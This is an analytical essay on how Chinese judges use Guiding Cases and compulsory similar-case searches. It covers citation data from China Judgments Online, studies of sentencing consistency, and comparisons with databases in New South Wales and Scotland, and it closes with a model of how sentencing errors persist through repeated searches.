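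Fan cites official figures showing that 3,256 of roughly 3,500 courts had software that automatically suggests similar cases by the end of 2021. But Yuan tried Shanghai's system only a few times, because it suggested too few cases or inaccurate ones and ran only on computers connected to the court's internal network. Yuan mostly used China Judgments Online, and switched to commercial databases when the site's connection became unreliable.

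Zuo Weimin, a law professor at Sichuan University, heard similar complaints from judges elsewhere when he visited courts in a city he does not name (*热与冷*, "Hot and Cold", 2019). Some said that the official system could not find precisely similar cases. Its results came from a few provinces, such as Henan and Shandong, and clustered in certain years, with none from the years between. Many judges used commercial search sites instead. Officials had promoted Jiangsu's smart trial system as a model, but some judges in the province's lowest courts said they had never used it.

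Zuo did not count answers, and the software has improved since his visits. But in 2024 Xiao and colleagues listed problems with the platforms' data, information processing and algorithms, and with how judges should cite the cases the platforms offer.

Judges used past cases despite poor software. Gu Peidong, also at Sichuan University, argues in *判例自发性运用现象的生成与效应* ("The Emergence and Effects of the Spontaneous Use of Precedents", 2018) that the practice was already spreading quietly and widely before the national rule made searches compulsory. He attributes it to the online publication of cases, gaps in the written law, and litigants who looked for cases that helped them. Gu expected judges' decisions to improve as litigants on each side competed to bring the best cases they could find, though this depends partly on what judges do with those cases.

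### What judges write down

Researchers tested this by reading 10,105 judgments from China Judgments Online. Between November 2021 and January 2022, they searched the database for the Chinese terms for "guiding case" and "similar-case search". The search for "guiding case" covered judgments from 2019 to 2021 and returned 4,794. The search for "similar-case search" had no date limit, since the national rules only began in mid-2020, and returned 5,311.

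Most of the first group was irrelevant. Litigants had often mislabelled typical cases, cases from the official Gazette or other published examples as "guiding cases", and in one judgment the court did the same. After removing these references and others they could not identify, the researchers had 1,039 judgments left. In the second group they removed only 366, because few people use the term "similar-case search" loosely.

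They then combined judgments from the same dispute. An appeal judgment usually copies the arguments from the first trial, so a single reference to a Guiding Case can appear in two or three judgments. Some disputes also produce many near-identical lawsuits. One property developer lost at least 57 cases in the same court to different buyers over the same contract clause, and appealed at least 35 of them. The researchers counted all 92 judgments as one dispute. This left 806 disputes involving Guiding Cases and 2,883 involving similar-case search.

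| What the court did | Guiding Cases | Similar-case search |
|---|---|---|
| Cited or applied a past case | 197 (24.4%) | 171 (5.9%) |
| Considered past cases but did not apply them | 74 (9.2%) | 247 (8.6%) |
| Searched and found no similar case | – | 7 (0.2%) |
| Did not respond to a party's case or request | 524 (65.0%) | 2,458 (85.3%) |
| Other | 11 (1.4%) | – |
| Total | 806 | 2,883 |

Judges most often did not respond to the similar cases in their judgments. For Guiding Cases, this breaches their duty to respond. They have no such duty for other similar cases, so a judgment that does not mention them can be proper.

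The 65% also understates how often courts ignored litigants, because in 173 of the 806 disputes the court brought up the Guiding Case itself. Litigants cited a Guiding Case in 622 disputes, and courts did not respond in 524 of these, or 84%. Courts considered the case in the other 98 and openly followed it in 24, about 4% of the 622. Litigants submitted a similar case or asked for a similar-case search in 2,626 disputes, and courts gave no answer in the judgment in about 94% of them.

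These figures do not prove that judges ignored good arguments. Yuan says that parties rarely cited useful cases, and many litigants clearly did not know how to use them. Most of the 11 "other" disputes involved litigants who had submitted a Guiding Case as evidence of what had happened in their own dispute. The Supreme People's Court had to explain to a multinational bank, represented by a well-known Beijing law firm, that evidence must establish facts about the case at hand. Another court confirmed that a Guiding Case was authentic but declined to accept it as evidence.

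The sample includes about 43% of the judgments from those three years that explicitly cited a Guiding Case, based on a count of 2,407 by the editors of a large commercial database. A keyword search misses any judgment that leaves out the party's argument altogether, so the true rate of silence would be higher. It also misses judges who use a case without naming it, as most did in the Hangzhou experiment. Other researchers have used software to look for wording copied from Guiding Cases, and found that judges rely on them without citation many times more often than they cite them.

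Even so, judges rarely cite Guiding Cases openly. Judgments that used a Guiding Case, whether or not they named it, peaked at 2,215 in 2020, or about one in 13,000 of the 28.7 million cases Chinese courts resolved that year. By the end of 2022, more than half of China's courts had never cited one.

References to similar-case searches accumulated faster than references to Guiding Cases. Judges openly discussed a search or its results in 425 disputes in the first 17 months of the national rules, or 25 a month. They discussed Guiding Cases in 271 disputes over three years, or between seven and eight a month. Much of the difference is probably because there are far more similar cases than Guiding Cases. Judges did not have to mention similar cases, and about a decade earlier they could have been criticized for doing so.

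### What the parties cannot see

An intermediate court in Gansu province said in a 2021 appeal that a judge may have searched for similar cases even if the judgment does not mention any.

The judge's confidential report on the search goes into the *fujuan*, an auxiliary volume of the case file that is closed to the parties and their lawyers. When judges do mention a search in the judgment, they almost never identify the cases they found.

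Yuan writes that the search report usually copies out the reasoning of each similar case without analysing how it applies, so a reader would struggle to see the link to the current dispute. The judges' meetings that discuss the case receive the report, and it stays in the file if there is an appeal or retrial. A higher court can therefore read a list of similar cases that the person bringing the appeal has never seen.

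Suppose the robber's lawyer submits three lenient judgments, while the judge's assistant finds six harsher ones. The judge imposes 49 months and mentions none of the nine. The lawyer can argue that the sentence is too long, but can't point out that the robber in one of the six harsher cases carried a gun, or that a higher court has since overturned another of those judgments. Lawyers are best placed to notice that a past case is wrong or different because they have a reason to look, but they don't know which cases to check.

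Outside researchers have the same difficulty. Zuo warns that published judgments contain only a small part of the information behind a decision, and that the decisive part may be in judges' trial reports and the records of their discussions.

Appeals give parties only limited help when a court does not respond to a Guiding Case. Of the 524 disputes in which this happened, 355 were already on appeal and another 49 were applications for a retrial, so the court that did not respond was often a higher court. One appeal court in Guizhou agreed that the trial court should have responded, but called this a "minor defect" that did not affect the decision.

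A few courts have been stricter. In two cases, judges threw out a decision and ordered a new trial because the lower court had not responded to a Guiding Case. Higher courts used firmer language when they sent back an equipment-rental dispute in Liaoning and an insurance dispute in Shanxi because the lower courts had not searched for similar cases. Three of these four examples come from Liaoning province, so they may reflect its high court's approach more than the country's.

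In all four, the higher court objected to a missing step. The researchers found no judgment in which a higher court openly reversed a decision because the lower court had failed to follow or had misapplied a Guiding Case. China's procedural codes do not list failure to follow a Guiding Case as a ground for reversal, although it could contribute to a finding that the court applied the law wrongly.

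This weakens Liu and Hu's explanation that judges follow higher courts because they fear reversal, but does not refute it. An appeal court can change a result without mentioning the past case that persuaded it, and a lower judge may expect this. A district court judge in Hubei wrote that a judgment of the intermediate court directly above had "weak, latent binding force", which is almost exactly the label Liu and Hu give to such cases. That judge gave weight to a decision from the court that would hear the appeal. A Guiding Case from Beijing may carry less weight, despite its higher rank.

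### The pedestrian with osteoporosis

When judges discuss a Guiding Case, they tend to read it narrowly. Guiding Case 24 is by far the most cited, accounting for 247 of the 806 disputes and 101 of the 173 in which the court raised a Guiding Case unprompted. Without it, courts would have openly followed a litigant's Guiding Case in only 10 of 476 disputes.

In this case, a car hit an elderly pedestrian on a crossing. The collision was minor, but the pedestrian had osteoporosis, which weakens the bones, and suffered a fairly serious fracture. An assessment attributed 25% of the injury to the pedestrian's physical condition. The court still refused to reduce what the driver's insurer had to pay, because having fragile bones is not a fault. On a loss of 100,000 yuan, the insurer would pay the full amount instead of 75,000.

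Common-law lawyers would recognise a general principle here, which they call the eggshell-skull rule: someone who injures another person must pay for the actual harm, even if a healthier victim would have suffered less. Most Chinese judges have not treated the case this way. They have declined to apply it, or reduced the compensation, when one of these facts was different:

- The injury developed over time instead of appearing immediately after the accident.
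- The victim had a disease, such as a heart condition, serious hypertension or dementia. Courts class osteoporosis as a natural change that comes with age.
- The money would not come from the compulsory insurance that Chinese drivers must carry.
- The accident did not happen in traffic. One court refused to apply the case to an eye injury caused by a child playing with a twig.

Some victims with serious illnesses lost 80% to 90% of their compensation this way. Several courts justified the limit on insurance by explaining that the policy of paying in full belongs to the compulsory scheme and may not extend even to other kinds of vehicle insurance. But judges often give hardly any reason. In the 74 disputes where a court considered a Guiding Case cited by a litigant and did not follow it, it was acceptable to explain the decision in a single sentence, such as a remark that the facts were different.

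In a 2013 article, Yu Tongzhi, the senior criminal judge who recommended the criminal divisions' own journal, set out a method for comparing facts, which China Justice Observer's *How Chinese Judges Search for Similar Cases* (2020) summarises. A judge first identifies the "necessary facts", meaning those the earlier court had to rely on to settle the disputed point. The new case counts as similar if it matches on all of them and no other difference is important enough to change the legal assessment.

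The method depends on which facts the judge calls necessary. If the necessary facts of Guiding Case 24 are that the victim was blameless and had a condition that made the injury worse, the case could cover injuries from twigs, dogs and falling tiles. If they also include a road accident and compulsory insurance, it covers almost no other kind of case. Yu accepts that judges must use their discretion to widen or narrow the list of necessary facts. China Justice Observer notes the paradox that the Supreme People's Court created these systems largely to limit that discretion.

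A few courts have read the case more broadly. Some mentioned it, usually in half a sentence, in disputes about unlicensed medical treatment or fights. A Beijing district court applied it to an injury caused by an animal. The losing side objected to this extension, but the intermediate court upheld the decision without saying whether the broad reading was right. Higher courts usually seem to leave this question open, so the broad and narrow readings coexist.

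Judges therefore seem to use Guiding Cases as templates, following a case when its facts fit and setting it aside otherwise. A case that fits gives them a ready answer approved by the Supreme People's Court. Guiding Case 24 is probably cited so often because traffic accidents are so common. In a later article, *效力抑或效用* ("Binding Force or Usefulness", 2022), Gu describes and approves of a similar attitude. He argues that past cases matter in China mainly as a store of judges' experience, and that designing the system around their binding force misses most of their value.

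### Using a search to settle facts

Some judges use similar-case search to help them decide questions of fact, a purpose that the rules do not mention. In most legal systems, a precedent helps a judge answer a question of law, while the parties prove the facts with evidence. The 2020 Opinions do not limit Chinese judges to using similar cases for questions of law, and a database of judgments also contains many facts.

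In 2021 a court in Yingkou, a city in Liaoning, had to decide how much a lorry's owner had lost for each day the lorry was off the road. The judge searched for other judgments from the city to find the usual daily rate, and explained that this would save the parties money. The search was sensible because the sum was modest and many courts had already considered the question. But the usual rate depends on the size of the lorry, the year, and whether the earlier courts had good evidence. The parties could at least dispute the figure, because the judge said where it came from.

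In a more troubling case, a Beijing court had to decide whether a husband and wife shared responsibility for a debt. Its search found two judgments that another Beijing court had issued six months earlier about a different debt of the same couple. The court took into account facts from those cases and statements the wife had made in them about the couple's finances. It is unclear whether the creditor knew of the earlier lawsuits. The court was using the past judgments as evidence about the parties, and parties usually have a chance to challenge evidence before a court relies on it.

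Courts also look up litigants' histories. Chinese consumers can claim punitive damages for some defective goods, and certain people buy such goods repeatedly in order to sue. Judges often refuse these "professional counterfeit hunters" consumer status, sometimes relying on a sentence in Guiding Case 23. Courts commonly identify them by searching for and counting the claimant's earlier lawsuits. One claimant complained on appeal that this invaded her privacy, and the appeal court answered that the first court had simply been doing its job.

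A search of this kind takes minutes and can reveal that someone has given different accounts to different courts. But the database is incomplete, so a person whose lawsuits all appear in it may look more litigious than one whose lawsuits do not. The researchers had fewer than 18 months of judgments under the compulsory rules and could not tell whether these were isolated cases or the start of a new practice.

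### Extra work, caution and cover

Searching takes time, and judges and their staff seem to limit how much they spend on it. The reports Yuan describes are thin, as one would expect from busy people who must produce a list of cases but gain little by analysing it. Delegating the search to interns also saves time. Yuan does not present this as laziness, and says that many judges and assistants, especially in developed cities, now regard a search as a normal part of legal research whenever a case needs more than the direct application of a statute.

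Past cases matter most when a judge wants to depart from them. When a meeting of colleagues or a committee discusses a difficult dispute, the judge presents the similar cases orally. According to Yuan, this also alerts the others to the political or social implications of the proposed ruling. The committee is generally very cautious about letting a judge distinguish a Guiding Case or a similar judgment of the Supreme People's Court.

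This caution is surprising because many judges ignore Guiding Cases in their judgments without consequence. The difference may depend on who notices the problem. Judges can leave a litigant's citation unanswered because higher courts seldom punish the omission, but when a judge's own report shows a conflict with the Supreme People's Court, colleagues have to take a position on it. A judge who wants to avoid a long discussion has a reason to find the case similar, or to describe it briefly.

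Fan explains how performance reviews could add to the pressure. Courts tie bonuses, promotion and keeping the post to reviews of a judge's cases, and these reviews rely heavily on figures that are easy to count. Fan also quotes a 2021 book on Shanghai's courts that calls official guides to deciding similar cases the yardstick for whether a judge has decided a case wrongly. Fan argues that once deviation alerts are added, a judge who cares about career and income does best by using little discretion, meeting the formal standards and closing cases quickly. Fan drew on official documents and theory and did not interview judges, so the argument shows what the incentives favour but not how many judges respond to them.

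The same incentives would naturally make a list of matching cases reassuring to judges who answer personally for their decisions, though Yuan does not report that judges feel this way. If someone later complains about the robber's sentence, the judge can show superiors six similar judgments in the file. A judge who gave a lighter sentence for good reasons would have only those reasons to offer.

Search results do not always make judges more timid. In 2018, at a circuit court of the Supreme People's Court, Yuan read a report by a judge's assistant on a complicated retrial. The assistant had found several high-court judgments that supported the proposed ruling and one from another circuit court that opposed it. She set out the opposing judgment's reasoning and refuted it point by point. Yuan thought judges and assistants at that level felt free to do this because they had so much discretion,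 and regretted that such a careful analysis would not appear in the published judgment.

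## Whether similar cases are decided more alike

Judges rarely mention their searches, so researchers can't tell from citations whether searching has made judgments more alike. They have to compare the judgments themselves, which requires measures of how similar two cases were and how similarly the courts treated them, and both are hard to construct.

### Comparing judgments in pairs

The usual method compares pairs of judgments. A program splits each text into the facts, the court's reasoning and the sentence. It then scores every pair on how similar the facts are, how similar the reasoning is and how far apart the sentences are. If courts treat like cases alike, pairs with nearly the same facts should have nearly the same sentence, and the gap between sentences should widen as the facts diverge.

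A sample of *n* judgments contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 523 judgments make 136,503 pairs. Each judgment appears in 522 of those pairs, so one extreme sentence affects all 522. A statistical test that treats the pairs as independent will greatly understate the uncertainty in its results.

The simplest way to score how similar the facts of two cases are is to count the words in each text and compare the counts using cosine similarity. A more forgiving score, the word mover's distance, gives each word a learned vector and finds the least total distance needed to move the words of one text onto those of the other. "Knife" is close to "blade" and far from "compensation". A "relaxed" version matches each word to its nearest counterpart, which saves a lot of computing when there are millions of pairs.

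Neither score reflects which words matter in law. Two accounts of a robbery can match almost word for word even if one robber took 500 yuan and the other took 500,000. Judges also write up the facts knowing what they have decided, so a judge who wants to be lenient may leave out an aggravating detail. The written facts will then fit the sentence better than the real facts did.

Scores for reasoning have a different weakness because judgments often contain boilerplate. Many state that the defendant confessed and may therefore receive a lighter punishment, but one judge who writes this may have reduced the sentence by two months and another by a year. The Hangzhou experiment also suggested that what influenced a judge may not appear in the reasons at all.

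Sentences are harder to compare when they have more than one part, such as a prison term and a fine. Euclidean distance squares the difference in each part, adds the squares and takes the square root. If one robber gets 36 months and a fine of 5,000 yuan, and another gets 42 months and a fine of 2,000 yuan, the distance is √(6² + 3²) = 6.7 when fines are counted in thousands of yuan. When they are counted in yuan, the distance is about 3,000, and the six-month difference in prison time has almost no effect on the result. Researchers who choose the units are therefore also deciding how many yuan a month in prison is worth, even if they don't realize it.

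Tata, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Unwarranted Disparities in Sentencing in Scotland*, list factors that a fair comparison of sentences would have to hold constant, including the seriousness of the offence, whether the person was convicted of several equally serious offences, earlier convictions for similar crimes, the plea, the offender's health and family duties, and time already spent in custody. They had hoped to run such an analysis for the Scottish Sentencing Council, which advises on sentencing there, but found that Scottish agencies either did not collect this information or held it in forms that researchers could not, in practice, access or combine with other data. They concluded that the evidence for or against unfair differences in Scottish sentences is weak. These gaps are a reason for caution about studies that rely only on the text of judgments.

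### Two studies of Chinese judgments

Mingyang Chen (2024), in *Does China Achieve the Goal of Treating Like Cases Alike?*, applied this method to 523 Chinese judgments, using word counts and cosine similarity to compare the texts and Euclidean distance to compare the sentences imposed. (This is not the Chen who ran the Henan experiment.) Cases with more similar facts had more similar reasoning, but neither similar facts nor similar reasoning had a statistically significant association with closer sentences. Chen concludes that Chinese courts do not yet decide like cases alike, and blames judges' professional training and influences from outside the law, though comparing texts cannot identify either cause.

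A larger study covered 5,839 robbery judgments and 12,243 theft judgments from 2018 to 2021, taken from China Judgments Online. The researchers scored the similarity of facts and reasoning with the relaxed word mover's distance and used linear regression to test whether similar cases were treated alike. They found consistent treatment more often than inconsistent treatment. Reasoning was more consistent than sentencing, and an inconsistent sentence sometimes came with a proper opinion. Complex cases had more consistent reasoning than simple ones but less consistent sentences.

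Both studies find that Chinese courts agree more in what they write than in the number of months they impose. This is plausible because the criminal code tells judges which circumstances count but seldom how much each is worth, so two judges can list the same circumstances and impose terms a year apart. Similarly, Zhang and Dou's prediction program got the charge right far more often than the prison term.

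But crude measurement would produce the same pattern even if judges were consistent. The program scores similarity from wording, and the same author writes both the facts and the reasoning, so two judgments about stabbings will score as similar on both. Sentences depend on details that the scores capture poorly, such as the sum taken or a previous conviction. If the similarity scores are noisy, their correlation with sentences shrinks towards zero. Complex cases contain more such details, which could explain why their sentences looked less consistent. The studies are therefore decent evidence that Chinese judgments use similar reasoning in similar cases, but much weaker evidence that the sentences are arbitrary.

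Neither shows what effect similar-case search had. The robbery and theft judgments date from 2018 to 2021, so a researcher could compare those from before and after the compulsory-search rules of July 2020, but the comparison would still not show which judges had searched.

### Bail decisions in Texas

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying a simpler decision with better records. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 22,361 bail hearings from 2020 to 2025 in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Magistrates chose between releasing a defendant on a promise to return, called a personal bond, and requiring money before release. The analysis covered 21 magistrates, and the records included the charge, the defendant's age, past offences, earlier warrants and much else.

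The researchers first looked for decisions that did not fit the magistrate's own habits. For each magistrate, a program found all the short decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant is under 25) that predicted their decisions about equally well. The researchers called a case unexplainable if all of these trees got it wrong, which happened in about 18% of cases. They read the records of 100 of these cases and found an ordinary reason every time: somebody had ticked the wrong box, the magistrate knew of a case in another county, or the details of the offence mattered.

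In one pair of cases, two men charged with family assault looked much the same in the data. One had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle during an argument and got a personal bond. The other had punched his wife repeatedly and hit their three-month-old child, and did not get one. A program that compares records would count the different decisions as inconsistent, although hardly anybody reading the two files would.

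After removing the unexplainable cases, the researchers could describe most magistrates with a decision tree of at most five levels. For 17 of the 21, the tree matched at least 85% of decisions. That figure overstates how well the trees fit, because the researchers had already removed the hardest cases. If a tree matches 85% of the remaining 82% of decisions and misses all the others, it matches about 70% of the total.

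The researchers then tested consistency with triplets, each made up of one magistrate's decision, a similar case decided by the same magistrate, and a similar case decided by a colleague. They drew about a thousand triplets for each pair of magistrates. Most magistrates matched their own earlier decision 60 to 80% of the time, with an average of 76%, but matched a colleague's decision only about 55% of the time. Some disagreements were easy to describe. For example, the models for two magistrates gave opposite answers in 94% of cases where the defendant was 24 or younger.

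Manchanda and colleagues compare these percentages with 50%, which they treat as the result of guessing. But magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of the hearings, so two hearings picked at random would end the same way 71% of the time (0.825² + 0.175²). The triplets presumably had a more even mix of outcomes, because otherwise similar cases before different magistrates would have ended the same way less often than random ones. The right benchmark is probably between 50% and 71%, which makes 76% much less impressive. A magistrate who refused everyone a personal bond would also score 100% for self-consistency without weighing anything.

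The gap between 76% and 55% is more informative than either number, because both come from the same starting cases. Magistrates seem to have fairly stable habits that differ from one magistrate to the next. A search that shows judges what their colleagues do would address this gap, but the study did not test whether such a search closes it.

### Looking for a before and after

No study appears to have isolated the effect of similar-case search on sentences, appeals or reversals. Chen and Li (2020) write in *How Will Technology Change the Face of Chinese Justice?* that China's central government mostly encouraged court technology and left the means to local authorities and private firms. Some systems spread across the country and others stayed small experiments. Courts therefore got similar tools at different times, so researchers could look for an effect by comparing courts that had the tools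 with courts that did not yet have them.

Courts that adopt these systems early are probably unusual, though. They may be richer, or have a president who wants uniform sentences and would have pushed for them without the software. If their sentences become more alike, the president may be the reason.

A comparison of all Chinese courts before and after July 2020 would be less reliable. In 2018 China added a scheme to its criminal procedure law that gives lighter sentences to defendants who admit guilt and accept the proposed punishment, which by itself could change how much sentences vary. Courts also published a far smaller share of their 2022 criminal judgments than of their 2018 ones. If they withheld unusual judgments first, published sentences would vary less even if judges had not changed how they sentence.

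Comparing cases in which judges searched with cases in which they didn't would also be misleading. The rules call for a search when the law is unclear or the case is going to a judges' meeting, and judges would disagree more in such cases anyway. Searching would therefore appear to make judges less consistent.

Courts already count appeals and reversals, but a falling reversal rate doesn't by itself show that lower courts are making fewer mistakes. The rate would also fall if lower and appellate courts consulted the same past judgments and made the same mistakes.

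The best evidence of this general kind concerns a sentencing guideline, which tells judges directly how to arrive at a sentence. Researchers in England and Wales examined the guideline using sentences from around 2011. After it took effect, legal factors explained more of the variation in sentences, and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) among sentences for exactly the same recorded type of offence fell by a statistically significant amount. However, the unexplained variation fell steadily through 2011, which could also have happened if judges were already converging for another reason.

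A court system could reliably test whether similar-case search makes sentences more alike by introducing the tool in its courts in random order. Researchers would match each case with a similar one decided by another judge in the same court, then average the differences in sentence length. Suppose this average gap falls from 10 months to 7 in courts with the tool, and from 10 to 9 in courts still waiting for it. The tool's effect is then (7 − 10) − (9 − 10) = −2 months. The waiting courts show how much sentences would have converged without the tool, and the random order rules out the possibility that some courts got it first because their presidents were keen on it.

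The researchers would need every judgment, including unpublished ones, and a record of what each judge searched for. The Supreme People's Court is well placed to supply both, since courts now upload their judgments to its internal database and judges file reports on their searches. The researchers would also need details that the judgments leave out, which such projects tend to struggle to collect. From 2010 to 2015, judges in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, had to fill in a form on the harm, culpability, criminal record and plea in each case they sentenced. Tata and colleagues report that judges returned over 90% of forms in some places, but only 60% overall in the final year. The Sentencing Council then dropped the survey to spare judges the work.

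### The New South Wales database

Judges looked up past sentences by computer long before China's smart courts. In New South Wales, Australia, the Judicial Commission launched its Sentencing Information System in September 1990. The Commission was created partly because a report had claimed that District Court judges sentenced drug offenders inconsistently. The system later became the Judicial Information Research System, or JIRS.

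A judge using JIRS picks an offence, can narrow the results by features such as the offender's age, and sees a graph of the penalties that courts have imposed. The system also holds appeal judgments, summaries of them and guides to sentencing principles. Preston and Donnelly's *The establishment of an environmental crime sentencing database in New South Wales* describes a later addition that comes close to a similar-case search. For environmental offences sentenced since 1998, it records 17 characteristics of the offence and the offender, and a judge can go from the graph to the sentencing remarks in each case. Preston was the chief judge of the court concerned and Donnelly worked for the Commission, so they knew the system well and had reason to like it.

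Unlike China's search tools, the graph shows every recorded sentence. A judge can see that a proposed term is near the top of the past range, which six search results may not show. But the graph also groups together offences of very different gravity, so the courts there warn against treating the statistical range as the right range for a particular case.

In a 1988 survey, before the launch, 84% of judges and 81% of magistrates said it was always or often useful to know the range of prison sentences for an offence. The figures were 74% and 83% for knowing how often courts had used each penalty for similar offenders. Preston and Donnelly write that by 2008 parties routinely relied on the statistics in trial courts and on appeal. It is harder to know how often judges consulted them privately.

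The graphs alone probably did not make sentences consistent. In the 1999 case *Henry*, nearly nine years after the launch, the state's appeal court concluded from the Commission's own figures that sentences for armed robbery were inconsistent and too lenient. It issued a guideline that described a common type of armed robbery by seven characteristics and recommended four to five years in prison for it.

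Barnes and Poletti (2003), in *Sentencing Trends for Armed Robbery and Robbery in Company*, compared robbery sentences from the two and a half years before the Henry guideline judgment with those from the two and a half years after it. JIRS was running throughout, so its existence can't explain a change. In a longer study of the three years after the judgment, *Sentencing Robbery Offenders Since the Henry Guideline Judgement*, Barnes and Poletti (2007) credit the guideline with bringing consistency to robbery sentences. The study had no other state for comparison, so some of that consistency may be due to other changes. Still, ignoring an appeal court's guideline is riskier for a judge than ignoring a JIRS graph, because the judge has to expect an appeal. In China, a Guiding Case differs from an ordinary search result in the same way, at least on paper.

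The Commission might reply that it never aimed for identical sentences. The Judicial Commission of New South Wales' *Research and sentencing* describes consistency as "uniformity of approach", meaning the consistent application of settled principles. The law that set up the database also provides that it does not limit a judge's discretion. By this standard, courts can be consistent even when their sentences vary a good deal, so that variation is a poor test of whether JIRS has worked.

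Records that span many years also become hard to compare when the law changes. In September 2018 the state abolished good behaviour bonds, community service orders and one kind of suspended sentence, and replaced them with new orders. The old graphs therefore showed magistrates penalties that courts could no longer impose. LSJ's *New sentencing statistics now available on the Judicial Information Research System* reports that the Commission had to adapt its statistics to the new options.

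### Scotland's abandoned database

Scotland's experience shows what can happen when nobody has to use or maintain such a system. In 1993 senior judges there started a Sentencing Information System for the High Court, the country's highest criminal court, with researchers at the University of Strathclyde. Ministers were proposing legislation to restrict judges' discretion, and the judges wanted to show that they could pursue consistency themselves.

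This account comes from Tata and colleagues, who include one of the system's developers. The team found the courts' administrative records inadequate, so it went through court archives instead. It eventually covered about 15,000 cases, or all the sentences the High Court passed from 1989 to 2003, including those on appeal. Judges could see the pattern of sentences in similar cases, sometimes with short remarks by the sentencing judge.

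The hardest problem was how to describe a person convicted of several crimes at once, such as a robber who also stabbed a witness and stole a car. Some judges said they thought of such a case as one main offence with extras, while others saw a single course of conduct. The database let judges search either way. The same problem arises with China's search tools, and software that ranks cases by comparing whole texts leaves the judge to resolve it.

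Judges consulted the system only if they chose to. Court clerks were supposed to add new cases as they happened, but the court service decided against the training and quality checks that the researchers had recommended. A senior clerk said that professional staff would simply know what to do. Clerks gradually entered fewer cases, and judges lost interest as the database went out of date. The threat of legislation had receded and some judges who had championed the project had moved on, so nobody with authority had a reason to rescue it.

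The system's effect on Scottish sentences is unknown. Its main weakness was institutional, and China has addressed this by making searches compulsory in some cases and counting judges' use of the Case Database in their evaluations. But a duty to search keeps a system in use even when its results are poor, whereas Scottish judges who stopped using an outdated database also stopped learning from it.

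### Why less spread can mean worse decisions

Even if a study found that similar-case search had narrowed the spread of sentences, that would not show that the sentences were better. The table compares five hypothetical courts before they had a search tool with two possible results afterwards. Each court sentences a robber, and the example assumes that the cases are alike and that 36 months is the right sentence in all of them.

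| | Sentences (months) | Average | Variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 24, 30, 36, 42, 48 | 36 | 72 | 72 |
| After, with harsh past cases | 47, 48, 48, 48, 49 | 48 | 0.4 | 144.4 |
| After, with slightly harsh past cases | 39, 40, 40, 40, 41 | 40 | 0.4 | 16.4 |

The variance measures how far the sentences are from their own average, and the average squared error measures how far they are from 36. The two are related:

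average squared error = variance + (average − right sentence)²

If the past cases are harsh, the courts become almost perfectly consistent, but every robber serves about a year too long. If the past cases are only slightly harsh, the courts are just as consistent and their decisions are much better than before, though every sentence is still too long. Measuring only the variance would not distinguish these two results.

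The formula also gives the largest shared error at which consistency still helps. In this example the variance falls by 71.6, so the search helps as long as it moves the average by less than √71.6, or about 8.5 months. The harsher lists in the robbery experiment raised the average sentence by 12.5 months compared with the balanced lists. If a search engine skewed every court's results that much, these five robbers would have been better off with the old disagreement. Where courts already disagree widely, even a mediocre common standard may be an improvement.

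In real cases, nobody can look up the right sentence. Researchers could ask several experienced judges to read a sample of full case files, without telling them the sentence or whether the court had the search tool, and compare the sentences they would give with those the courts gave. This is slow, and the reviewers may share the courts' mistakes, but it would provide some evidence of whether the sentences were right, which variance does not measure.

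Sentences can also become more alike when they should differ. Suppose one robber confessed and returned the money and deserves 30 months, while another did neither and deserves 42. If their judges follow the same list of similar cases and both impose 36 months, the first sentence is six months too long and the second is six months too short.

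## How an old error survives repeated searches

Once a court uploads a judgment, later judges may find it when they search. If following harsh past cases led the judge to set too long a sentence, the judgment adds another harsh case to the database. How long the original error lasts depends on how much weight judges give to the search results and how fast new judgments replace old ones.

### A model of judges who average

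The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real court. Suppose the robberies that a search can find have an average sentence of *x* months, while judges who had never seen them would choose *m* months on average. Each judge compromises between the two, giving the past average a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

sentence = w × x + (1 − w) × m

Each year, new judgments replace a share *r* of the pool. The official preference for cases from the past three years suggests that *r* is about a third.

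Say the old average is 60 months because courts used to exaggerate the seriousness of some detail, and judges now think, correctly, that 36 is enough. If *w* is 0.5, they impose 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 36 = 48 months in the first year. Two-thirds of the pool still averages 60 and the new third averages 48, so the pool's average falls to 56. The gap between the pool and the judges' own view has shrunk from 24 months to 20. It keeps shrinking by a sixth every year, because a third of the pool moves half of the way. For any weight and any rate of replacement, each year multiplies the gap by

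1 − r × (1 − w)

The last column of the table assumes that judges' own views have a standard deviation of 10 months. Each judge's own view has a weight of only 1 − *w* in the sentence, so the standard deviation of their sentences is 10(1 − *w*) months.

| Weight on past cases (w) | Gap after five years | Time for the gap to halve | Spread between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 months | 1.7 years | 10 months |
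| 0.5 | 9.6 months | 3.8 years | 5 months |
| 0.9 | 20.3 months | 20 years | 1 month |

A higher weight makes judges more consistent but also slows the correction of the error. At a weight of 0.9, the judges' sentences differ by only a month, but after five years a robber would still get about 18 months too many. Anyone who measured only the spread between judges would see a great success and miss this error.

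Nobody has measured *w* for working judges, and calculating it from the robbery experiment by Wang and colleagues would require the average sentence on each list.

The model slightly overstates the gap under a strict three-year limit, because it removes old and new cases at the same rate. A search that showed only the past three years would always drop the oldest cases, and the gaps after five years would be 0, 5.5 and 18.8 months. The model understates the gap for curated cases, because the three-year preference does not apply to Guiding Cases, and a reference case stays in the People's Courts Case Database until someone removes it. If editors replaced one case in twenty each year with a recent decision, a weight of 0.5 would leave a gap of 21 months after five years.

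### When judges share the error or see different lists

In this example, the judges' own views are more accurate than the database, but real judges' views may not be. If judges think 50 months is right when 36 is, the pool will settle at 50 whatever weight they give the search results. The search then affects only how soon the pool gets there, and abolishing it would not correct the error.

Judges' own views also come partly from past cases. A new judge who learns from searches what sentence a robbery deserves may adopt the old average as a personal opinion. Suppose the judges' view moves a tenth of the way towards the pool's average each year, while the pool moves towards the judges' view as before. The two then meet in between, at 45 months with a weight of 0.5 and at 54 months with a weight of 0.9. After that, nobody would notice a problem, because the judges' honest opinion would match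 the database. This version of the model is the most worrying because part of the error becomes permanent.

Showing judges different random sets of cases makes their sentences less consistent without correcting the error any faster. Suppose each judge gets six cases at random from a pool in which sentences have a standard deviation of 12 months. At a weight of 0.9, the spread between judges is then about 4.5 months, compared with 1 month when all judges see the same cases, because each judge copies a slightly different average. The average sentence is no closer to 36 months.

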